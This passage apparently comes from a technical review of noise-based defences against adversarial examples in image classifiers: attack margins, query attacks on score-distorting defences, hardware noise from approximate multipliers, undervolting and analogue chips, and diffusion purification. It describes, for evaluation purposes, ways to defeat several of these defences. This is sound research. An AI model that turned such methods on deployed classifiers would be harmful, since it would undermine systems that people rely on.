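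OptMargin and the Shadow Attack work on the same principle, and neither relies on a large κ.

### A large margin or a fitted one

An attacker who raises κ doesn't need to know anything about the defence. Dziedzic and Krishnan describe this as a way to get past any type of input noise, by making the adversarial change so large that noise strong enough to overcome it would also stop the classifier from recognising the image. Each step of the attack runs the network once instead of 20 times, and the attacker can use the same image against several defences.

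The disadvantage is that the attacker has to guess how much margin is enough. In the table, noise with σ = 0.05 requires a margin of 1.7 logits on the curved boundary, so an attacker who sets κ = 40 to be safe adds a lot of unnecessary distortion. OptMargin defeated region-based voting on CIFAR-10 with less than half the distortion of a κ = 40 attack, which gives an idea of how much an attacker could avoid.

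Fitting the attack to the noise matters most when the attacker has a strict distortion limit. A fitted attack may find an image within the limit even when no image there has a margin of 40 logits. Without such a limit, or if the attacker doesn't know the defence, using a large κ is simpler.

### One attack against several defences

An attacker may know that a defence uses noise without knowing which kind. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested whether an attack based on a guess can still succeed. They built adversarial CIFAR-10 images against one defence at a time and tried them on six defences. They kept the attack weak by allowing it only one step to adapt to the assumed defence. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly after each defence had processed them.

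| Images built against | Frequency compression | Fewer colour levels | Singular-value compression | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.32 | 93.01 | 93.12 | 92.53 | 91.60 | 91.35 |
| Frequency compression | 0.20 | 80.75 | 83.05 | 81.15 | 79.65 | 78.70 |
| Fewer colour levels | 3.85 | 0.70 | 43.60 | 47.30 | 60.45 | 62.35 |
| Singular-value compression | 1.99 | 47.96 | 0.77 | 46.52 | 62.87 | 65.75 |
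| Gaussian noise | 4.45 | 48.70 | 44.80 | 51.50 | 61.75 | 60.15 |
| Uniform noise | 3.45 | 30.30 | 30.60 | 30.15 | 48.05 | 51.55 |
| Laplace noise | 3.05 | 23.35 | 24.60 | 23.80 | 39.15 | 46.70 |

Images built against Laplace noise transferred best. They reduced accuracy to 3.05% under frequency compression and 23.80% under Gaussian noise, but only to 46.70% under Laplace noise itself. The paper's text doesn't match its table on two points: it gives about 23.8% as the maximum for the random defences, and it calls the fixed ones fully broken. When Dziedzic and Krishnan allowed unlimited adaptive steps, accuracy fell to 0%.

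The attack did worst against Laplace noise, where it should have done best if it had learned something peculiar to that noise. A better explanation is that the search pushed the images deep enough to survive some strong noise, so weaker disturbances were unlikely to bring them back. Laplace noise also reduced accuracy on clean images the most, which suggests it was the strongest of the six disturbances. Dziedzic and Krishnan similarly found that images built against uniform noise transferred better than those built against Gaussian noise, and they attribute this to their uniform noise being stronger.

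The three forms of compression show the opposite pattern. Each makes the same errors every time, so an attacker can exploit them without pushing the image far into the wrong class's region. Accuracy under the targeted defence fell below 1%. But the images built against frequency compression barely affected the other defences, which still classified about 80% of them correctly.

An attacker who is unsure of the defence should plan for the strongest noise the classifier could tolerate. A defender gains little by keeping the type of noise secret.

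### Attackers who can only send queries

All this assumes that the attacker can compute gradients, either on the real network or on a copy. Many classifiers run on a remote server, where an attacker can only send images and read the replies. Noise is more effective against these attackers.

A score-based attack uses the probabilities or logits the classifier returns. The Square attack, for example, changes a randomly placed square of pixels, queries the classifier, and keeps the change if the correct class's lead has shrunk. Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label and need many more queries. A randomised defence can make a change that helps the attack look harmful, and each mistake wastes queries or moves the image the wrong way.

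*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by a fresh random number m before returning the scores. This never changes which class comes first, so accuracy stays the same. Suppose there are two classes, the correct one leads by 2 logits, and m is 1. The returned probability for the correct class is 88.1%. The attacker then finds a change that cuts the lead to 1.5 logits, but this time m is 5 and the returned probability rises to 99.9%, so the attacker discards a good change.

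The Square attack succeeded on every image against an undefended CIFAR-10 network. With m between 0.5 and 1,000, it succeeded on 43% of images within 10,000 queries per image. Adding noise to the input instead left the success rate at 79% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.44 percentage points.

Dashtbani and colleagues then let the attacker use EOT, which here means sending the same image k times and averaging the scores. The table gives the attack's success rate. The last column comes from a separate set of 1,000 images.

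| Defence | k = 1 | k = 10 | Highest for k = 25, 50 or 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, weaker setting | 56.76% | 82.70% | 96.97% |
| Input noise, stronger setting | 57.01% | 74.17% | 94.94% |
| Noise inside the network | 58.90% | 71.59% | 86.57% |
| Noise on the logits | 56.51% | 69.91% | 88.94% |
| Logit scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | 40.48% | 55.48% | 74.07% |
| Logit scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.34% | 42.53% | 75.73% |

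Logit scaling was the best defence at every k, but the attack's success rate rose under all the defences as the attacker averaged over more replies. Dashtbani and colleagues accept that enough repeated queries could remove the effect of the randomness. The defences still help because the attack needs more queries, and the repeated queries are easier to notice.

Averaging may not be the best attack on this defence, though. Multiplying every logit by m also multiplies the lead and the logits' standard deviation by m, so the ratio of lead to standard deviation doesn't change. An attacker could compute this ratio from a single reply and minimise it, since it reaches zero exactly when the label changes. In Dashtbani and colleagues' threat model, the server returns the scaled logits, which makes the calculation easy. Logarithms of the probabilities would also work, unless m is so large that most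 of the probabilities round to zero. The EOT results therefore don't show how well logit scaling would resist an attack designed for it.

A defence can also mislead the attacker without randomness. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) alter the returned probabilities so that the direction an attacker infers from them points as far as possible from the one that would reduce the correct class's lead. The top label stays the same, and a limit on the total change keeps the scores roughly usable. Because the error is a consistent bias, averaging repeated replies doesn't remove it.

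They tested this on an ImageNet network against EOT with k = 10 and against the Pendulum attack, which Dashtbani and colleagues had designed to break an earlier defence that also distorts scores in a fixed way. The Pendulum attack reverses direction whenever the search gets stuck, and it raised the success rate against that earlier defence from 45.80% to 81.42%.

| Defence | EOT | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
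| Earlier fixed distortion | 21.94% | 40.53% |
| Random logit scaling | 36.19% | 23.55% |
| Gradient confusion | 24.04% | 30.12% |

Javeri and colleagues take the higher figure in each row as the worst case, which puts gradient confusion ahead. But the ordinary Square attack, with a limit on the change to each pixel value, had already succeeded on 33.83% of images against gradient confusion on the same network. If the adaptive tests used the same limit, neither was as strong as the attack they were meant to improve on. EOT gains nothing from averaging when the defence returns the same reply every time. If the total number of queries is fixed, repeating each query ten times leaves the attacker with a tenth as many steps.

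Logit scaling and gradient confusion don't change the predicted label, so they can't stop an adversarial image that already exists. An attacker who builds a high-confidence example on a substitute network and sends it once never uses the defended network's scores. Decision-based attacks don't use them either.

### How recent studies test their defences

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more careful tests of a random defence. The classifier consists of oscillators, small rotating vectors that pull their neighbours towards the same direction. The oscillators start each run in random directions, so the classifier's output varies. The classifier first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, and is then trained on labels.

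On CIFAR-10, the classifier labels 86.81% of clean images correctly. Under AutoAttack-rand, a standard pair of gradient attacks for random classifiers, its accuracy fell to 76.63%, averaged over five trained networks. The attack used 20 EOT draws per step and could change each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels. Two further results looked reassuring. Accuracy under PGD fell from 79.80% with 10 steps to 76.10% with 100. The Square attack, which doesn't use gradients, left accuracy at 81.81%, so the gradients helped the attacker.

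A simpler attack did better than all of these. Habibi and colleagues built adversarial images against an ordinary ResNet-50 and sent them to the oscillator network, whose accuracy fell to 70.59%. An attacker with full knowledge of the network could send the same images, so a gradient attack that leaves accuracy at 76.63% has missed adversarial examples that exist within its limit. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge this and write that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce accuracy further.

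An attacker could try both methods on each image and keep whichever works. We can estimate from the paper's figures how much further this would lower accuracy. It would stay near 71% if both methods fooled the network on largely the same images, and fall to about 60% if they fooled it on entirely different ones.

When Habibi and colleagues gave each oscillator four dimensions instead of two, accuracy on clean images rose to 92.06%, but accuracy under attack fell to 0.03%. They suggest that two dimensions tie the oscillators together more tightly, but the two-dimensional network may just have gradients that are harder to follow. Testing it on adversarial images built against the four-dimensional network, whose gradients an attacker can clearly follow, would help decide between these explanations.

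Other studies still don't let the attacker adapt. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, attacked a network that outlines nodules in ultrasound images. They measured its accuracy with the Dice score, which is 1 when the predicted and true outlines coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. One attack added noise resembling the natural speckle of ultrasound, and the other disturbed a band of spatial frequencies. The three defences blurred, rescaled or filtered the image, and two of them did so randomly.

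The speckle attack lowered the mean Dice score from 0.76 to 0.47, and the three defences raised it to between 0.55 and 0.57, recovering 28% to 36% of the loss. The frequency attack lowered the score to 0.65, and no defence improved it significantly. The defences had almost no effect on the score for clean images.

Dietrich and McShannon built the attacked images once, against the undefended network. They describe this as standard practice for black-box defences, and as realistic because a hospital might add a defence without telling anyone, but they also list it as a limitation. Their attacker can send the network up to 500 queries per clip. Once a hospital has installed a defence, those queries would return the defended network's outlines, so the attacker could run the same search without knowing about the defence. The recovery of 28% to 36% therefore applies only to images prepared before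 the defence went into use.

### Checks that would make a claim credible

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender has to show that no attack works. Tests can't prove that, but they can expose defences that only hide the gradient. Four warning signs cover every such defence that Athalye and colleagues knew of, each of which showed at least one:

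- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative search is getting stuck.
- An attack without access to the network does better than one with full access, as happened with the oscillator network.
- An attack with no limit on distortion doesn't reach 100% success. With no limit, the attacker could replace the whole picture.
- Trying 100,000 or more random points near an image finds an adversarial example where the gradient attack found none.

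To test a random defence, evaluators should also attack the complete system with the noise switched on, and keep increasing the number of EOT draws and attack steps until the success rate stops rising. If the defence includes a step that can't be differentiated, they should try more than one stand-in for it. Repeating the test with the noise switched off or held fixed would show how much of the protection comes from the randomness rather than the network.

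An evaluation should also include high-confidence examples made on a separately trained network at several values of κ. These don't depend on the defence's gradients, and they test whether the defence can correct examples that lie deep in the wrong class's region. An image should count as safe only if every attack in the evaluation fails on it, because a real attacker can choose the one that works.

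Evaluators can start testing a defence against query-based attacks by averaging its replies. They also need an attack that cancels the defence's particular distortion, for example by taking the ratio of logits when the defence scales them, as well as attacks that use only labels or images transferred from another model.

Finally, an evaluation should say how many times the attacker may submit the same image. If fresh noise corrects an attacked image 90% of the time, a single attempt will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of 22 attempts succeeds is about 90%.

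## Does noise from the hardware itself protect a classifier?

Some chips make arithmetic errors because their designers traded accuracy for speed or lower power consumption. If these errors also undo attacks, the defender gets a noise-based defence without having to add one. Researchers have tested this idea with approximate multipliers, random changes in numerical precision, low supply voltages and analogue chips.

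### Approximate multipliers

Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues (2020), in *Defensive Approximation*, replaced the exact multipliers in a network's convolution layers with a simpler circuit. A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a mantissa that holds its digits. Guesmi and colleagues simplified only the mantissa multiplication, which uses most of the power, because errors in the exponent can badly damage accuracy.

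A multiplier adds up many partial products using small circuits called full adders. An exact full adder takes three bits, A, B and the carry C from the previous position, and returns their sum as a two-bit number. The simplified version ignores C and returns B as the sum bit and A as the new carry, so its output is 2A + B. The error is A − C, so the circuit is right when A equals C, which is the case for four of the eight possible inputs.

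Guesmi and colleagues ran 100 million random multiplications, and 96% of the results were too large in absolute value. The mean relative error was 33%, yet accuracy on clean images fell only from 97.93% to 97.67% on MNIST and from 81% to 80% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy probably fell so little because most of the errors go in the same direction. If every product grew by a third, the logits would grow roughly in proportion and few labels would change, so only the variation in the error from one product to the next acts as noise.

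They then built adversarial images against the exact network and tested them on the approximate one. Eight attacks that had always fooled the exact network fooled the approximate one on 1% to 28% of the MNIST images and 12% to 38% of the CIFAR-10 images. The Carlini-Wagner attack had the lowest success rate on MNIST, at 1%, and succeeded on 17% of the CIFAR-10 images.

Guesmi and colleagues don't state a value of κ. They describe the attacker's aim as minimising distortion, so the Carlini-Wagner images probably lay close to the decision boundary. When Samavatian and colleagues raised the attack's confidence against other approximate multipliers, the protection disappeared.

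Guesmi and colleagues attribute the protection partly to higher confidence on clean images. Of 1,000 clean digits, 74.5% had a softmax probability more than 0.8 above the runner-up's on the approximate network, compared with fewer than 20% on the exact network. But larger logits would raise these probabilities without moving the decision boundary, so higher confidence doesn't show that an attacker has to change the image more.

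A direct attack on the approximate network is better evidence. With full access to that network, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a mean L2 distortion 1.23 higher than on the exact network, and DeepFool needed one 5.12 higher. The approximate network was therefore harder to fool, though the test covered only a few images because each took five to six days to simulate. An attacker could avoid this delay by building high-confidence examples on the exact network, which runs at normal speed.

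### Random changes of precision

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) use rounding as the source of noise in *2-in-1 Accelerator*. Their chip picks a number of bits at random and rounds the network's weights and activations to that precision. On a scale from −1 to 1, for instance, a weight of 0.300 might become 0.299 with 8 bits and 0.286 with 4. Changing the precision slightly shifts nearly every value in the network.

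Adversarial images built at one precision were less likely to fool the same network at another, even when the two precisions were close. Fu and colleagues trained the network to make this even less likely. At each training step, they picked a precision, built adversarial images at it and updated the network on them. They also kept separate normalisation statistics for each precision.

The table shows accuracy for networks adversarially trained with and without random precision. The PGD attack took 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet.

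| Network | Random precision | Clean images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | No | 82.02% | 51.17% |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | Yes | 82.16% | 65.15% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32 | No | 85.25% | 54.61% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32 | Yes | 81.52% | 66.75% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | No | 60.21% | 32.77% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Yes | 64.58% | 42.88% |

The gains are large, but the attacker in these tests also picked a precision at random. Fu and colleagues argue that this loses no generality, because a defender could respond to a cleverer attacker by favouring the more robust precisions. But the list of precisions is short, so an attacker can use EOT to average the gradient over all of them instead of sampling. With 12 precisions, that takes 12 gradient computations per step.

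PGD has no confidence setting either, so these figures don't show how deep an image must be to survive every precision on the list.

### Low supply voltage at inference

Undervolting causes errors because transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, give the delay t of a logic gate as

t ∝ V / (V − V₀)^α

where V is the supply voltage, V₀ is the threshold voltage of the transistor and α is typically between 1 and 2. The chip reads each result at a fixed clock tick. If the delay is longer than the time between ticks, the chip may read a bit before it has settled, and a 0 can become a 1 or the reverse. Near the lowest workable voltage, faults become exponentially more frequent as the voltage falls. The power used for switching falls with V², which is why engineers undervolt chips in the first place.

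Majumdar and colleagues report that undervolting corrected 50% to 55% of adversarial images on average. It detected 77% on DenseNet, a CIFAR-10 network, and 90% on VGG16 after each network was retrained on its own softened probabilities, a technique borrowed from defensive distillation. After ordinary retraining with the errors present, detection averaged 56% on DenseNet and 76% on VGG16.

The table gives the results for VGG16 after this second kind of retraining, when the errors flip half the bits in each affected value. About 90% of clean images kept their correct label.

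| Attack | Target class | Mean softmax confidence | Detected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | Any | 63.9% | 70% | 10% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | Least likely | 75.25% | 100% | 65% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | Next | 76.3% | 96% | 66% |
| DeepFool | Any | 79.59% | 76% | 38% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | Least likely | 84.4% | 100% | 49% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | Least likely | 91.8% | 100% | 63% |
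| Carlini-Wagner L0 | Next | 92.9% | 92% | 51% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | Next | 94.7% | 96% | 62% |
| Elastic-net L1 | Next | 95.5% | 94% | 59% |
| Elastic-net L1 | Least likely | 100% | 100% | 61% |

Majumdar and colleagues don't state the confidence parameter, but the distortions suggest k = 5 or k = 10 for most of the targeted attacks. The softmax values also suggest small margins. With a thousand classes, an image with 75% confidence can have a margin of at most about 8 logits. The elastic-net attack on the least likely class may have produced larger margins, since its mean confidence rounds to 100%.

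Correction doesn't fall steadily as softmax confidence rises. But each row of the table is a different attack or target, tested at one setting on 100 images, so the table doesn't show the effect of changing confidence alone.

Majumdar and colleagues injected bit flips into the accelerator instead of lowering the voltage to cause them, and simulated them in software for the retraining experiments. They did this because the accelerator on the test board shared its power supply with the processor running the control software, which crashed frequently when the voltage dropped. The team did measure energy use at low voltage. Correction would save about 30% of the energy, while detection would use about 70% more because it also needs an error-free run.

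Part of the correction may come from the new weights rather than the errors. The attacker built the images against the original network, and a slight change in the weights could restore the correct label of an image near that network's decision boundary. Running the retrained network without errors would show how much the new weights contribute, but all three designs that Majumdar and colleagues compared include the errors.

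### Analogue in-memory computing

An analogue chip can multiply and add without moving the weights out of memory. It stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a few memory devices and applies the layer's inputs as voltages. The current through each device is the product of its voltage and its conductance, and the currents in a column add up to the layer's weighted sum. No analogue quantity is exact, so these sums contain errors.

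Lammie, Büchel and colleagues tested whether hardware noise protects a classifier, using the IBM HERMES Project Chip, which stores about 4.2 million weights in phase-change memory (*The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, 2024; journal version in *Nature Communications*, February 2025). They trained a small residual network for CIFAR-10 with noise on its weights, so that it would tolerate the chip's errors, and then ran it on the chip. The network was 84.31% accurate there, compared with 88.42% for the original network in ordinary software.

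They used PGD, the Square attack and OnePixel, which changes only a few isolated pixels. They looked only at images that each system had labelled correctly before the attack, so that the chip's ordinary mistakes would not count as successful attacks. All three attacks succeeded least often on the analogue chip, then on a digital accelerator with 4-bit weights, then on the noise-trained network in software, and most often on the original network.

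The comparison favoured the chip, though. Every other system was tested on images built against it, while the chip was tested on images built against a software model of it. Lammie and colleagues therefore ran PGD and OnePixel on the chip itself, using 1,000 test images. The new images fooled the chip more often than those built on the model. They still succeeded less often than images built and tested on the digital accelerator, so some protection remained.

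To find out which errors mattered, they simulated one noise source at a time and adjusted each to reduce accuracy by 5 percentage points. Noise on the column outputs protected the network better than noise on the weights. They conclude that protection depends on the size of the noise and whether its effect varies with the input, but hardly on its location. But the effect of their weight noise always varied with the input and that of their output noise never did, so the experiment can't separate dependence on the input from location.

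The chip was too small for larger networks, so Lammie and colleagues simulated them. One was RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. Another network classified photographs of 10,000 plant and animal species. Attacks again succeeded less often on the simulated analogue chip than on the digital systems.

None of these attacks requires the wrong class to win by a set margin. PGD may have produced some high-confidence errors, but Lammie and colleagues varied only the number of steps and the allowed distortion. Their study therefore doesn't show whether the chip's noise would undo a high-confidence attack.

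### Which errors can an attacker learn?

Some hardware errors are the same on every run, and an attacker can include them in a copy of the network. Others change from run to run.

| Source of error | Same image again on the same chip | Same image on another chip of that design |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate multiplier | Same errors | Same errors |
| Random precision | Errors change with the precision | Same list of precisions |
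| Low voltage, as Majumdar and colleagues describe it | Errors mostly in the same places | Errors in different places |
| Inaccurate programming of analogue weights | Same errors until someone reprograms the chip | Different errors |
| Analogue read and output noise | Fresh errors | Fresh errors |

Guesmi and colleagues' multiplier always gives the same result for the same two numbers. Anyone who knows the circuit's design can therefore reproduce every error, although Guesmi and colleagues call the errors difficult to predict.

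Undervolting gives each chip its own pattern of errors. Majumdar and colleagues tested two attackers who knew about the defence but didn't have the target chip. One added random errors while searching for adversarial images, and the other used a different undervolted chip. At an error rate of 0.2%, the defence detected 88% of the first attacker's images and 81% of the second's. At 2%, it detected all of them. A single image is therefore unlikely to fool every phone of the same model. An attacker who owns the target phone could work out its error pattern or run the search on it directly, but the tests don't cover that case.

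Lammie and colleagues did measure the target chip. For each block of memory, they sent in 2,000 known inputs x₁, x₂, … and recorded the outputs y₁, y₂, … They then looked for the weight matrix G that minimises

‖Gx₁ − y₁‖ + ‖Gx₂ − y₂‖ + …

The fresh noise largely cancels out over so many measurements, but the fixed programming errors remain in G. With these weights and the inputs they had recorded at each layer, they could calculate gradients on an ordinary computer.

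The described attack runs the chip once for each step. Averaging over several runs, as in expectation over transformation (EOT), might make the attack stronger. The attacker would need detailed access to the chip's internal signals, and the resulting images would be specific to that chip.

In simulation, attacks succeeded about equally often whether the errors stayed fixed or changed on every run, but the risks in use differ. If the errors stay fixed, an image that has worked once will keep working on that chip, and taking a vote over several runs doesn't help the defender. If the errors change, voting helps, but the attacker gets another chance each time they submit the image.

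### Low voltage during training

Omidi and colleagues undervolted a real graphics processor, an NVIDIA RTX 3090. They multiplied two arrays of numbers a billion times at normal voltage and at the lowest stable voltage, then compared the results bit by bit. Nearly all the flipped bits were in the mantissa, mostly in its less significant positions. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes a number by roughly one part in ten million, whereas flipping an exponent bit at least doubles or halves it.

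These faults barely changed a trained network's accuracy. Majumdar and colleagues injected much larger errors by flipping half the bits in each affected value, which would often include the most significant ones, so their correction rates can't be applied to this processor. The processor's faults may not be typical of other chips either, as Omidi and colleagues note that low voltage reduces accuracy on other hardware.

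The reported benefit came from undervolting during training. Omidi and colleagues trained LeNet, VGG-6 and MobileNetV3 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at normal and low voltage, using the same random seeds and settings, both with and without adversarial training. They then attacked every network with PGD while it ran at normal voltage. The networks trained at low voltage were more accurate under attack in every comparison, and training them used 34% to 39% less power.

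Omidi and colleagues suggest that tiny errors accumulate over millions of training steps and steer the network towards a solution that is less sensitive to small changes. They call the results preliminary. The networks were small, and the gain was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3, which they attribute to its greater depth. PGD was the only attack tested, so the training may have made gradients harder to follow without making adversarial images harder to find. Testing with the Square attack, which needs no gradients, could help to show whether this happened.

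*Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2025) also reports that training with hardware errors made networks designed for another kind of analogue memory significantly more robust, even when the training used only limited information about the errors that would later occur. Lammie and colleagues' noise-trained network was also harder to fool than the original when both ran in ordinary software.

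In that software test and in Omidi and colleagues' experiments, the network makes no random errors when it classifies an image, so any protection comes from its weights rather than from noise moving an adversarial image back to its original class.

### Why hardware noise can't overturn large margins

Hardware designers keep errors small enough for clean images to keep their labels, which also limits the errors' effect on attacks. If errors rarely change a margin by more than 5 logits, they will usually undo an attack with a margin of 1 logit when they reduce that margin, but they will almost never undo one with a margin of 40. An attacked image may be more sensitive to errors than a clean one, because the boundary can curve around it. But a κ of 20 or 40 can give it a margin several times that of an ordinary clean image, so it would have to be several times more sensitive for errors to change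 its label as often.

The experiments fit this explanation. Guesmi and colleagues also tried Bfloat16, a number format that keeps only 7 of the 23 mantissa bits and changes each number by less than 1%. It neither reduced accuracy nor made the network more robust. On MNIST, 6% of the Carlini-Wagner images fooled the network when it used another approximate multiplier with a mean error of 12%, compared with 1% for their main design, which had a mean error of 33%.

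Lammie and colleagues found the same trade-off when they simulated noise on the weights. Noise that lowered accuracy by 1 or 2.5 percentage points gave some protection, but much less than the real chip did. The noise matched the chip's protection only when it lowered accuracy by about 5 points. The conductance of phase-change memory also drifts over time. In a simulation of a week of drift, accuracy fell from 87.06% to 80.87%, while robustness tended to increase.

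Training can increase the amount of hardware noise a classifier tolerates. Majumdar and colleagues' VGG16 network lost almost all its accuracy on clean images when 2% of its values contained errors. Retraining restored accuracy to only about 80%.

Lammie and colleagues expect the protection to shrink as engineers make analogue chips more precise. They suggest that designers could keep some of the noise, or add it to other kinds of chip, with a small loss of accuracy. Designers would need stronger noise to undo deeper attacks, and that would reduce accuracy further.

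## Can denoising or a computed counter-perturbation restore the label?

A defender can add only as much random noise as the classifier can tolerate on clean images, which is too little to restore the labels of high-confidence adversarial examples. The defender might get round this limit by adding strong noise and having a second network remove it before classification, or by computing a change aimed at undoing the attack.

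### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, it sees images with known amounts of added noise and learns to predict the noise. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such a model to clean attacked images. Their method, DiffPure, has three steps:

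1. Shrink the attacked image x′ slightly and add Gaussian noise ε, giving √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · ε. A setting t* between 0 and 1 controls the amount of noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises.
2. Hand the noisy image to the diffusion model as if the model had produced it halfway through generating a picture. The model removes the noise in many small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each one.
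3. Classify the result with an ordinary classifier.

Neither network needs any training on adversarial images.

On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly used t* = 0.1. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) describes the noise schedule. Under that schedule, with pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1, t* = 0.1 is equivalent to noise with σ ≈ 0.17 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, which has a length of about 9.4. Noise a third as long lowered the accuracy of Dziedzic and Krishnan's classifier on clean images by more than 20 percentage points, but DiffPure still labelled 89.02% of clean images correctly. The networks differ, but the gap is large. DiffPure does better because its diffusion model, which was trained on every noise level, removes the noise before the image reaches the classifier.

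Nie and colleagues prove that adding more noise to attacked and clean images makes them harder to tell apart. Noise also makes images of cats harder to tell from images of dogs, so the proof doesn't show that the correct label can still be recovered.

The length of an attack still matters after denoising. The bound from Pinot and colleagues on Gaussian noise also covers DiffPure, because once the noise is added, no later processing can make the clean and attacked images easier to distinguish. At σ = 0.17, an attack of length 0.33 can lower the chance of a correct label by at most 67 percentage points, but one of length 1 can lower it by more than 99. A denoiser lets the defender add more noise before the object becomes unrecognisable, but longer attacks still require stronger noise.

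### What the rebuilding can lose

If too much noise is added, little of the cat remains, and the diffusion model may produce a convincing dog instead. Nie and colleagues found that accuracy on clean images fell steadily as t* rose, while accuracy under attack first rose and then fell. The best t* was between 0.075 and 0.15 for the three attacks they tried on CIFAR-10. Defending against StAdv, which shifts parts of the image instead of changing pixel values directly, required the most noise.

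Some labels can be recovered after much more noise than others. In detecting whether a person in a photograph wore glasses, t* = 0.5 still gave 93.77% accuracy on clean images and 90.63% under an attack that changed each pixel value by up to 16 on a 0–255 scale. Glasses are a large feature, and a diffusion model trained only on faces is unlikely to turn a face into something else.

Nie and colleagues also prove a bound on the distance between the purified image x̂ and the original x. With high probability,

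‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖ + C₁ · √(exp(2γ) − 1) + γ · C₂

where γ grows with t*, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. They use it to argue for keeping t* small. But the right-hand side is never smaller than the attack's own distortion, so the bound doesn't show that purification brings the image any closer to the original.

Purification is especially likely to damage fine detail. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested purifiers in front of a vision-language model that answered questions about text in photographs. When the purifier first shrank each photograph to 256 × 256 pixels, the size its diffusion model was built for, accuracy on unattacked photographs fell by 35.7 percentage points. Purifying overlapping tiles at full resolution and taking a vote over 20 purified copies reduced accuracy by only 4.0 points.

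In a second task, the model had to choose the right product from five on a web page. Lin and colleagues altered the photograph of one wrong product, by up to 64 of 255 steps per pixel value, to make the model pick it. With the purifier in place, the model chose correctly on 85.0% of 60 attacked pages. With JPEG compression, coarser colours or plain noise instead, it chose correctly on at most 40.0%, with a similar loss of clean accuracy. The attacks built to survive compression and resizing fooled the undefended model on only 62% of the pages, so the 85.0% is not the share of successful attacks that the purifier corrected.

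This is good evidence that purification can work against large, visible distortions when the attacker doesn't know about it. It doesn't show how recovery depends on confidence, because Lin and colleagues varied the size of the attacker's change, not the margin. In their web-page results, estimating the noise level or the attacked area from each input gave no more robustness than using a fixed noise level for the whole image, which counts against such estimates as a way to deal with stronger attacks.

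### Stronger tests lowered the early figures

In its first tests, DiffPure outperformed the leading adversarially trained networks. In 2022, Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, when each pixel value could change by up to 8 of 255 steps. The best comparable network trained without extra data reached 65.24%. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 steps, DiffPure's accuracy was between 41% and 44% on three classifiers.

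An attacker who plans for the purifier has to compute a gradient through all of its denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues saved memory by solving a second equation backwards through the process, but the numerical solver this requires can be inaccurate. Lee and Kim instead removed the same noise in fewer steps and computed the gradient through those steps directly. Using PGD and averaging over the noise, they reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84%.

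They also attacked GDMP, a diffusion purifier that keeps comparing the image it is rebuilding with its input to preserve the content. Earlier tests had computed the gradient as if the purifier left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why this approximation works for blurring and JPEG but not for diffusion purifiers, which make large structured changes even to clean images. An attack with a better gradient reduced GDMP's accuracy from 75.59% to 24.06%.

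*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) then corrected errors in earlier gradient code. It also questioned the practice of purifying each finished adversarial image only once, since a different noise draw might give a different label. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for classifiers that differ slightly between rows.

| Test | How the label is decided | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|---|
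| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack | One purification | 70.64% | not tested |
| Lee and Kim, PGD | One purification | 46.84% | 24.06% |
| Kassis and colleagues, AutoAttack | All ten purifications must be right | 17.19% | 7.03% |
| Kassis and colleagues, AutoAttack | Majority of ten | 39.45% | 16.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues, low-frequency attack | Majority of 128 | 2.73–3.13% | 0–0.39% |

The 17.19% alone does not show that purification fails on most runs. If every attacked image had an independent 84% chance of getting the right label on each run, all ten runs would be right for only about 17% of images. That would be a serious weakness if the attacker could submit an image repeatedly, but a majority vote would be right almost every time. The measured vote was right for only 39.45% of images, so most of the attacked images must have been wrong in at least half of their purified copies.

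*ADBM* (2024) reported similar figures for DiffPure under its own PGD test, between 41% and 46% depending on how the diffusion model removed the noise. Kassis and colleagues also tested MimicDiffusion, a purifier that builds a new picture from pure noise and uses the attacked image only as a guide. Its designers had reported 92.67% accuracy, but they left the guidance out of the gradient. When Kassis and colleagues included it, accuracy under a majority vote fell to 25.78%.

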